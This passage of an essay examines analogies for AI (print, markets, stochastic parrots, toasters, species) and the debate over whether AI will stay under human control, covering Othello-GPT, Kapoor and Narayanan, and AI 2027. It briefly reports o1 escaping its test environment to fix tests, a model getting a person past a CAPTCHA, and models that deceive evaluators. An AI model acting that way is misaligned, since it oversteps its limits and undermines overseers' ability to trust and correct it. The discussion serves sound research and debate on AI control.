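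AlphaGo is not a language model, so Farrell and colleagues could reply that their theory wasn't about systems like it. But the example shows that a program can go beyond what people have taught it if it can try things and see which work. Whether a language model can do the same depends on how developers train it, so the comparison with print can't settle the question.

### Markets make decisions too

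Farrell replies to Harari, though not explicitly, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay he wrote for Programmable Mutter after the joint paper. The essay discusses the *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Shoggoths were servants who rebelled against their masters, and AI engineers borrowed the name for language models that might have hidden goals. Farrell argues that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, and that people have lived among them for centuries. Nobody fully understands these vast systems, and they can ruin a person's life without any intent. He follows Shalizi in saying that they have "drives", such as a tendency to expand, but no agenda.

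Harari objects that a printing press makes no decisions, while AI does. Farrell can accept this and reply that markets and bureaucracies are better comparisons than print. A market sets a price that no individual chose, and a bureaucracy can refuse someone a pension even when every official involved would have liked to grant it. Societies therefore have long experience of systems that make decisions, and have built institutions such as election law and deposit insurance to restrain them. If AI now decides who gets a loan, we can learn from that experience without supposing that the AI wants anything.

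This is a good reply to the claim that AI is the first technology to make decisions, but it is not very reassuring, because a technology with no agenda can still contribute to a disaster. Farrell and Shalizi mention that provincial officials in Mao's China exaggerated their harvests. The central government took crops based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

The reply also leaves out a difference that matters for control. Farrell himself describes markets and states as systems that "run on human beings". A bureaucracy stops if its officials stay at home, and a market stops if nobody trades. People in these systems often feel they have no choice, but their cooperation is still necessary. An AI agent runs on computers and could keep working after everyone in the office had gone home. It would still need electricity and hardware, so people could switch it off if they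 noticed the problem in time and the agent had not found a way to stop them.

How well the theory does on the five questions depends on the conclusion drawn from it. One conclusion is that we should study AI's effects on knowledge and power as social scientists have studied those of print, markets and bureaucracies. All four summarise what people know in a form that others can use. Print, markets and bureaucracies had large effects because people relied on the summaries, and whoever controlled them gained power. We can check that AI shares this property by looking at how developers train it and what people use it for, without assuming anything about its future. The differences, such as the loss of sources, can be studied too. The comparison is a fruitful hypothesis when used this way.

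Farrell and colleagues also conclude that talk of superintelligent agents is a distraction. The comparison with print does little to support this, because something can both summarise human knowledge and act on it, as a civil servant does. Their claim that larger models will not become agents depends on how the models work, which should be settled by testing them. The joint paper leaves "hypothetical future AI systems" that are more like agents for a separate debate. Developers have since built agents around the same large models, so that debate is now about systems people already use.

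## What does "stochastic parrot" claim, and can evidence refute it?

Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents because they think a model only samples and generates text. "Stochastic parrot" is an older and blunter way of denying that a language model understands anything. "Stochastic" means random but following a pattern of probabilities, so a stochastic parrot is a machine that repeats language with some variation, without knowing what it means.

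### A warning about large models

The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether language models were becoming too big. Pollution was one of its first topics. Training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Bender and her colleagues also objected that developers were collecting more text from the internet than anyone could check, and that this text overrepresents the views of people who already have power.

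The parrot appears later, in a passage on why people find a machine's writing meaningful. When people talk, each guesses what the other knows and is trying to say. They do the same with text from a machine, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Bender and colleagues held that the text isn't grounded in any intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

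They then listed the harms this could cause. Models would repeat the prejudices in their training data, and extremists could fill message boards with fake supporters to attract recruits. Fluent text could also hide mistakes. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender recalled that she and her co-authors had thought this passage was "on thin ice". In late 2020, most people did not yet use language models to write text. A language model was usually one part of a larger system, such as a speech recogniser, where it helped choose the likeliest of several transcriptions.

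### The octopus at the end of the cable

Bender had already argued the point about meaning at greater length in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the *form* of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, from its *meaning*, which links the form to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation:

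M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) where someone can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it when they realise that the speaker wants a particular window open. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them.

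They illustrate this with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable.
2. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies accurately.
3. O grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit together.
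4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply.
5. An angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say. A would now discover the deception, if the bear did not get there first.

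The story supports two separate conclusions, that O never learns what words mean and that its ignorance will eventually show in what it writes. The second is a prediction about behaviour, and Bender and Koller tested it on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When they asked it about the bear, one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals", and it never continued with "eight". They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

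That prediction failed within the year. GPT-3 also learned only by predicting text, yet its largest version was good at subtraction. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, but it shows that the definition is a poor way to predict what a model can learn to do.

Bender and Koller had considered a similar case. Some researchers were building translation programs that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to copy. Bender and Koller admitted that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can likewise say that arithmetic, or giving advice on bears, doesn't require understanding. A person who says this every time a model succeeds can keep the claim that models don't understand, but can no longer use it to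 predict where models will fail.

#### Can text carry knowledge of the world?

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (2024), the philosopher Henrique Gomes and the AI researcher Vasudev Shyam reject the idea that O would need to visit the islands. They argue that people can gain knowledge from earlier knowledge, without direct contact with the thing they know about. A historian, for example, knows about Napoleon only from documents. Over centuries, people have written down an enormous amount of what they learned about the world, so a model trained on their texts can acquire some of that knowledge indirectly.

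Bender and Koller could answer that the historian learned to speak among people and objects, and understands the documents because of that. They cite research in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies also learn words best when an adult names something that both are looking at. This evidence does not settle whether each learner needs some contact with the world or whether it is enough that the people who wrote the texts had it, since a machine may learn differently from a child and from far more text.

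The octopus argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, from pairs of sentences labeled with how they are related, or from computer programs that come with tests of what they should do. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images too. So by its own terms, the 2020 argument does not show that today's chatbots can't learn meaning.

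The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes the same objection to the parrot. It says the term described models that had learned only to predict the next piece of text and were "nothing like today's". Bender has kept using the term for newer products. In the 2024 interview, she called the AI-written summaries above Google's search results "a stochastic parrot thing".

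### Can a description be false?

In May 2026, Bender returned to the phrase in *Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, 2026), which calls it a description or a metaphor, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She takes it from the verb "to parrot", not from the bird, and names the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "randomized parrots" as a forerunner. She had also explained the verb in the interview. To parrot something is to repeat it without understanding, whereas real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. The word "stochastic" is there because models seldom repeat their training data word for word.

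Bender is right that no experiment could refute the phrase "stochastic parrot" by itself, because it is a metaphor, which can be apt or misleading but not true or false. But the phrase sums up a sentence that describes in plain terms how a language model produces text, and that description can be false.

Whether a model writes "without any reference to meaning" depends on what meaning is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the parrot argument works only if meaning consists of speakers' intentions and reference to things outside language. According to some other theories, much of a word's meaning lies in how people use it alongside other words. If those theories are right, a model could learn part of that meaning from text.

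On Bender and Koller's theory, "stochastic parrot" is true almost by definition of any model that learns only from text. The description is therefore compatible with any test score and can't be used to predict one. Arguing that models can't do something requires a stronger version of the claim, which evidence might refute.

Bender has sometimes gone beyond describing how language models work and made claims about their abilities. The interviewers read her a remark by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had told students to have a language model copy TikTok, with all its users and music, in thirty seconds. Bender replied that "you can't instruct it to do that for you", and that Schmidt did not understand how language models work. She was right that a social network's value lies in its community, which no program can copy. But AI agents now do much of the work of writing large programs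 on request.

She also said that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance". This is defensible if she meant only that training to predict words does not directly reward truth. But if she meant that correct answers are lucky accidents, her claim can't explain why GPT-3's subtractions were usually right.

### Do models have any model of the world?

People draw at least three testable claims from the phrase: that language models have no model of the world, that they only recombine surface patterns, and that they can't produce anything new.

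The best-known early test of the first claim used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small version of GPT trained on the moves of 20 million games. Its training data contained only the names of the squares in the order of play, such as "E3", with no picture of the board or list of rules. Its only task was to predict a legal next move.

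After training, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It might have memorised the games, so Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. Even on games this copy could not have seen, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*, small separate programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time.

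A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal board, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity in the middle of a game until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, as they should if it was using the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to confirm that the internal board plays a causal role.

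In the original experiment, simple probes that only added up weighted signals had failed, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they failed because Othello-GPT recorded squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Simple probes trained to look for "mine" and "yours" worked well. So researchers who fail to find a model of the world inside a network may have looked for the wrong one.

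#### From Othello to language

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on enough games, the models predicted the next move well, and the researchers considered their evidence that the models represent the board internally more direct than earlier evidence.

Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and a list of moves is enough to reconstruct the board. Ordinary writing is vague, contradictory and sometimes false, but there is some evidence that models still learn about the real world from it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found a simple internal layout of places and dates in Llama 2. It also warns that a researcher may be able to read a city's position from a model's activity even if the model doesn't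 use it, and that two models may have similar internal layouts while responding to different things.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) gives a less favorable assessment. It accepts that such models learn game boards and geography, but cites failures to track how a situation changes and to reason through several steps of cause and effect. Small changes to the structure of a problem can also make them fail. These failures suggest that the models' picture of the world is incomplete rather than absent.

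Someone could accept all this and still call the model a parrot. Bender and Koller allow that a model can learn a kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, and they might say that Othello-GPT's board is just a deeper pattern in the moves. Salvaggio (2026), who read the 2021 definition line by line, takes a similar view. He thinks a language model may represent its own closed world of language, which reflects how people talk about things rather than the state of the things themselves. If a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, the answer it receives is more text.

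A clerk who checks the same timetable on a screen also learns of the departure only from text. Salvaggio could reply that the clerk knows what a train is from having seen one. The disagreement would then be the same as the one about the octopus, and no longer about whether the chatbot will get the answer right.

### Do models only recombine surface patterns?

A model that gives a sensible answer may be following the meaning of the question or merely continuing with words that usually go together. On most questions, either would produce the same answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) therefore designed tasks in which following the instructions requires an unlikely-looking answer.

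Researchers described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them or translate into them. The languages combined features that are rare in real languages with features that no known language has. The researchers gave no example sentences, so the models had none to copy. A model that relied on familiar word patterns would tend to make mistakes, because those patterns often suggested wrong answers.

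The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen (with and without its "thinking" mode), and collected 50 answers from each for every rule. Every rule had at least one model that clearly followed it, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Even Llama, which had been trained only to predict text, shifted its answers toward what the rules required, though less than the other models did.

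Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that familiar word patterns alone can't explain this behaviour. They don't claim the models understand as people do, and they found that familiar patterns still strongly influenced the models' output. Their results are early and come from part of a larger set of rules. But they were testing the claim that models can *never* get beyond surface patterns, and a few clear exceptions are enough to refute that.

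Someone could defend the claim by counting the rules of an invented language as patterns too. But as Zimmerman and colleagues point out, if patterns can be as abstract as we like, nearly everything a model does is pattern matching. So is much of what people do. We could then no longer infer what a model can't do from the fact that it only matches patterns.

### Can a parrot prove a theorem?

Mathematics is a good test of whether models can produce anything new, because a proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension,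 which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions the year before.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however fluently it is written. Its acceptance of this proof therefore can't be explained by a person reading meaning into it, as A does with the octopus's vague replies.

The proof very likely combines definitions and methods from the training data, as a sceptic might object, but human mathematicians also build proofs from definitions and methods they have learned. If recombination can solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for 35 years, then describing a proof as recombination does not show that the system is limited.

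Another reply credits the whole system rather than the language model inside it. A system can generate many attempts, check them and discard the bad ones, which a model predicting text cannot do alone. Margaret Mitchell, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, drew a similar distinction in her 2026 essay "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", applying the phrase to language models but not to the AI systems that companies build around them. Salvaggio also writes in *on flocks* of "stepping back" from the parrot when describing systems of agents, and prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

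This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim considerably. People mostly use AI systems, not bare language models. If the phrase applies only to a component, it sets no limit on what the whole product can do, just as we can learn little about a computer from the limits of a single transistor.

### What survives

People who say they have refuted the stochastic parrot, and people who say that nobody could, are often talking about different claims:

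| What people take the phrase to mean | Could tests of ability refute it? | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A system trained to predict sequences can't form a model of what lies behind them | Yes | Refuted by Othello-GPT |
| Language models only recombine surface patterns | Yes | Refuted, though such patterns still influence them |
| AI can't produce anything new | Yes | Refuted by new mathematical proofs |
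| A model trained only on text lacks meaning | No, if meaning requires a link to the world | Depends on the theory of meaning, and doesn't cover most current chatbots |
| A model has no inner life | No | Bender says it has none, but ability can't settle this |
| A model can't answer for what it writes | No | Still true |

In 2021, Bender and colleagues tied the dangers of machine-written text to the fact that it can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. A model that can prove theorems can still invent a court case, and nobody can hold the model responsible. Better models won't solve this problem, but a law that makes companies answer for their products' statements might, whether or not the models understand anything.

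*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, finds the phrase close to perfect as a two-word account of how language models work, because they learn by guessing the next word, answer with a probable continuation, and are not conscious. The author accepts that models built this way are useful to millions of people, and tells fellow sceptics to stop denying it. The author argues that this usefulness is the problem in education, because students use AI to avoid the effort that would have taught them something.

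The essay rightly avoids concluding that models must be useless because of how they work. But its claim that no objective measure can judge the quality of a model's output in general is too strong. That may be true of a poem or a summary, but there is such a measure for a proof in Lean, and often for a computer program. These are also the areas where it is easiest to train a model by rewarding correct results, so describing models only as guessing the next word leaves out a growing part of how they learn.

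Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, also keep the phrase while setting aside whether language models work. They ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and use the phrase to examine what people lose when they hand over their thinking, a question that no result in mathematics can settle.

### Would a parrot be safe?

None of this concerns losing control of AI. To apply the comparison to that risk, someone has to argue further that AI, like a parrot, understands nothing and is therefore just as harmless.

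Bender and colleagues put the word "dangers" in their title, and most of the dangers they described arise because the model doesn't understand what it writes. The translation program that turned "good morning" into a threat would have been less dangerous if it had understood either phrase. They worried about prejudice, deception and pollution, not about AI escaping human control, so it would be wrong to cite their paper as evidence that AI is safe in either respect.

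Inferring that a system is harmless because it lacks understanding also fails as an argument from analogy, for the same reason as the calculator comparison. A parrot is harmless because it is small and can do little, not because it understands nothing.

Chess programs show that a system can be extremely capable without understanding anything in Bender and Koller's sense. They don't know what a king or a war is, and they don't intend to communicate anything, yet they have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. They also show that a system can have a goal without communicative intent, since they choose moves that lead towards checkmate and set traps when that helps.

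Chess programs, like calculators, are safe because they can do so little. That reason does not apply to an AI agent with access to a company's email, bank account and computers. An agent that deletes the wrong records does the same damage whether it understood the order or merely produced a probable continuation of it.

A more careful argument for safety based on the parrot analogy relies on the three testable claims, which the evidence has refuted. To escape human control, a system would probably need to plan, predict how people will react and cope with situations that nobody has met before. If language models had no model of the world and could only repeat familiar patterns, they would be bad at all of this, and we could be fairly confident that they would not escape. The claims that the evidence has not refuted, about meaning, inner life and accountability, could all be true of a system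 that can plan.

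## Do these comparisons assume that AI will remain a tool?

Some people accept that AI can plan and still think it harmless, because they regard it as a tool. Their argument has three steps:

1. No tool has ever taken control from the people who used it.
2. AI is a tool.
3. Therefore AI will not take control from people.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, and few people dispute the first, so the disagreement is about the second. People who worry about losing control expect AI systems to choose their own actions and perhaps to resist being switched off, so they expect AI to stop being a tool. Answering them by saying that AI is a tool assumes the very point they dispute. The argument therefore fails the fourth of the five questions, whether we can check that AI has the shared property without assuming the conclusion.

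The mistake is easy to miss because "tool" has two meanings:

| Meaning of "tool" | "No tool has ever taken control" | "AI is a tool" |
|---|---|---|
| Something that acts only when and as people use it | True by definition | In dispute, especially for agents |
| Anything people make for a purpose | True so far | True, but leaves open whether people can control it |

The first step is obviously true in the narrow sense and the second in the broad sense, so the argument seems convincing when we read them that way, but the two steps are then about different things. If we use the broad sense in both, the argument becomes a prediction about AI based on past technologies, and its strength depends on how much AI resembles them.

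The second step is also about present AI, so it supports the conclusion about future AI only if we add the premise that AI will *remain* a tool. A chatbot that summarises a pasted text is a tool in the narrow sense, but the systems of 2030 may not be.

Only some of these comparisons assume that AI will remain a tool. People can use electricity to argue that AI will change work slowly without assuming this, since the argument depends on how organisations adopt technology. Bender's comparison to a parrot isn't about control, so it doesn't need the assumption either. But people do need it when they cite the calculator as evidence that AI agents are safe, or the printing press as evidence that societies will keep AI under control. Harari objects to the latter argument because a press cannot choose what to print.

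### Andreessen's toaster

The investor Marc Andreessen gives the plainest example in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to Fortune (2023), he argues that AI has no wants or goals, and so no wish to kill anyone, because it isn't a living thing. He adds that AI is a machine and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

Andreessen argued that AI, unlike animals, has not evolved to fight for survival. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will feel hunger or fear death. But it doesn't show that AI has no goals, because a system can get goals from its developers, as a chess program does. A toaster has no goals because nobody built it to pursue any, but AI companies now train agents to pursue goals and sell the agents for that purpose.

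Near the beginning of the essay, Andreessen describes AI as a computer program "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". But people can own something without controlling it, as when a dog bites a neighbour. If being under human control is part of what "AI" means, then AI can't escape control, but only because a system that escaped would no longer count as AI.

In *Why AI may not save the world*, a private-equity investor who shares Andreessen's optimism complains that Andreessen dismisses major risks with superficial claims. In fairness to him, most people in June 2023 knew AI as a chatbot that waited for their next question. The toaster comparison suited that chatbot better than it suits an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

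### Calling AI a new species

People who fear AI can make the same mistake in reverse. Their argument would run as follows:

1. When a more intelligent species meets a less intelligent one, the more intelligent species takes control.
2. Advanced AI is a new and more intelligent species.
3. Therefore advanced AI will take control.

The word "species" suggests living things that reproduce, compete for resources and try to survive. Calling AI a species therefore assumes that it will do these things, but whether it will do any of them is in dispute. Hinton avoided this mistake when he compared AI to a tiger cub, because he left open whether people can build AI that does not want to take over.

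Kapoor and Narayanan object that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it as something like a separate species. Sinha makes a similar objection in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), written just after President Trump told the United Nations that he preferred the term "super intelligence". Sinha argues that both the panic about rogue AI and the utopian hype rest on broken metaphors, which distort people's understanding and misdirect public concern.

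Names can do this, but "autonomous", unlike "species", has a testable meaning. Researchers can measure how long a system works without supervision and record whether it goes beyond its instructions.

### When does a system stop being a tool?

There is no sharp line between tools and agents. *AGI isn't just a technology* describes agency as a spectrum and places a chess program near the low end, because the program can choose its moves but only to play a good game of chess.

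A system can be an agent without access to email or bank accounts. One participant in an early online debate, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”?*, imagined a medical program that can only write reports but chooses them by predicting how the patient will react. It tells a sick man that he will soon die in terrible pain. The man kills himself, and the program counts the disease as cured. Another participant replied that such a program is an agent, because a tool would work out the best answer and present it without choosing the wording for its effect on the reader. By this standard, today's chatbots are not pure tools, because developers train them partly on how people rate their answers.

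*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two OpenAI models that took the initiative. One, o1, escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The other thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The page compares such models to a screwdriver that plans its way out of the toolbox.

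Both models were working on tasks people had given them, but they chose methods nobody had asked for. This doesn't show that AI has aims of its own, but people could lose control of a system that chooses its own methods even if its only aim is to finish its task.

### Do Kapoor and Narayanan assume their conclusion?

Kapoor and Narayanan also call AI a tool, one "that we can and should remain in control of". They use "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They say their essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition against every objection.

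Each of these three claims needs its own support, because a reader can accept one without accepting the others. The description could be true and the prediction false if AI changes. The prescription could be right even if the prediction is wrong, since people may fail to do what they should.

Their 2025 guide in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter makes this harder to judge. In it, they restate their core thesis that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society has many opportunities to shape the results. They call this a very weak claim and acknowledge that many readers find it "almost tautological".

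A claim that is nearly true by definition can't be evidence that people will keep control of AI, because it would also hold if they lost control. Kapoor and Narayanan also make the stronger claim that people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, which needs its own argument.

*AI is not normal technology* accuses them of jumping from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. This would be a serious objection to their claims about control if they had no other argument, but in the second part of their essay they make a separate one that doesn't depend on how fast AI spreads.

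#### Capability and power

The first step in that case is to divide "intelligence" into capability and power. A system's *capability* is what it can do, and its *power* is its ability to change its environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, a model that can fill in any payment order has no power over a company's money until somebody gives it access to the account.

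People who worry about AI fear that rising capability will lead to rising power, and enough power to a loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. People who expect superintelligence doubt this will work, so they put more hope in *alignment*, which means training AI to act as people intend, even when it is powerful.

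Kapoor and Narayanan give three main reasons for thinking that capable AI need not become powerful:

- *People decide how much power a system gets.* Organisations usually try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it breaks traffic laws on the way, its owners will shut it down long before they let it run a factory. Engineers can also limit what a system has access to, make its actions reversible, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs.
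- *Businesses have reasons to keep oversight.* AI that nobody controls well makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.
- *AI will not far outperform people who use AI.* Computers beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation. Kapoor and Narayanan think few other important tasks are like that.

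Kapoor and Narayanan don't assume that AI will stay under control, although a reader who remembered only the word "tool" might think they do. They give reasons to expect it, and each of these reasons could turn out to be false.

Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power has a weak point, because some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that is very good at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it, and one that is very good at persuading people can talk someone into giving it access. On persuasion, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at convincing someone to act against their own interests. They point out that in many tests of persuasion, the subjects give up little or nothing by being persuaded. In one study, the subjects only had to say what they believed or give a £20 bonus to charity, which people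 often do anyway.

Another difficulty is deception. The paperclip robot misbehaves early, when it can do little harm. A system that behaved well during testing and badly afterwards would pass the minor tasks and be given important ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI to detect deception.

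#### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject the idea that superintelligence is incoherent. They cite a spoof paper that uses the same kind of argument to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define, since a long, thin snake is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still clearly larger than a person.

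Alexander and colleagues also see no reason why AI should stop improving when it reaches human level. Forecasting has a limit, because some events are impossible to predict, but people keep finding ways to beat the best forecasters. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasters' accuracy, and he eventually identified "superforecasters", who did better than anyone before them. Researchers later did better still by combining many people's forecasts. Alexander and colleagues compare treating today's best as the limit to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

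Alexander and colleagues base their objection to control on a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. They agree that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubt that these measures would hold against a hostile superintelligence. They note that intelligence agencies use computer security but also try to make sure that their staff are loyal, which is closer to alignment.

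They use the Mossad comparison to explain what would follow if AI became superintelligent, and they give other reasons for expecting that it will. The comparison would itself beg the question if they used it to show that AI will become a hostile superintelligence.

In their guide in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander has misunderstood what they mean by human ability. They mean what people can do with all their tools, including AI, rather than with an unaided brain, so better AI makes people more capable too. They don't think forecasting has a fixed limit, since better polls allow better forecasts, but they doubt that huge amounts of computation would give AI the decisive advantage in forecasting that it has in chess. On safety, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

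This answer comes close to making the third reason true by definition, because a person who uses AI can always do at least as well as the AI by copying its answer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in chess a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. A person who defers does as well as the computer but contributes nothing and controls very little.

The same thing could happen in a company. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The AI would still be a tool in the sense that it only gave advice. But if executives nearly always followed that advice and could no longer judge it, calling the AI a tool would tell us little about who was running the company. To find out whether people were in control, we would need to know how often they overruled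 the AI and whether they were right to.

### What would stop AI from being normal?

The 2025 guide announced that Kapoor and Narayanan were preparing a joint statement with their opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to do AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Asterisk published the statement in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

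The two sides agreed that until *strong AGI* exists, AI will be a normal technology and "will mostly function as a tool", unable to work by itself for long periods. They define strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and work together at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

They also agreed that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, AI will not be normal. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this to happen, but they accept that in such a world their view has "failed and/or is no longer useful". They think companies can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience of the real world, which would slow its development. They think their framework might still apply if strong AGI came more gradually. Three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030,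 2033 and 2035 as their median estimates for its arrival. They added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as it approached strong AGI.

The joint statement is much more useful than the general claim that AI is a tool, because it names a condition under which AI would stop being one. People can look for signs of that condition.

Some of those signs have come early. Both sides thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, at least, they were wrong within a year, since OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The description of AI as unable to work by itself for long is also less accurate now that agents work through day-long programming tasks. These systems are not yet strong AGI, which would have to match the best people at almost everything, including learning a new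 job. But they count against a picture of the near future that both sides had accepted.

The practical advice in the statement doesn't depend on AI remaining a tool. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The *AI 2027* side adds that it might make sense to hand over important decisions to AI later, if people can first show rigorously that the systems are safe.

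Narayanan has since described the condition more narrowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, such as AI learning to improve itself. He expects people to keep doing the parts of each job that are hard to specify, even if AI takes over every task that someone can write down. In a note that September, he called this human bottleneck essential for staying in control because it gives people places in the process where they can check the work. He thinks the danger is a fully closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, and he suggests regulating that kind of process instead of limiting computing power.

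Narayanan here treats the human bottleneck as something people may have to protect by law. This is very different from saying that AI is under control because it is a technology like any other.

### Could AI become better than people at forecasting?

In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. The forecasting website Metaculus runs competitions where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. These come close to testing the prediction.

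A single contest could not settle the matter, because the result may owe something to luck. Metaculus also asks about many subjects besides geopolitics.

Results over many rounds could show which side is right. Kapoor and Narayanan think skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If so, AI should level off at about the professionals' score. Alexander and his colleagues would expect AI to keep improving and surpass that score.

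A clear victory for AI would weaken one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three reasons for expecting people to keep control of it, but even that would not show that people had lost control.

### Do businesses want tools or agents?

Years before ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents. Gwern was answering a proposal to make AI safe by letting it only give information, with people approving and carrying out every action. Despite the title, the argument is about what users and companies want. An agent is more useful and makes more money because it can act without waiting for someone to approve each step. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that acts can learn from the results and choose what to find out next.

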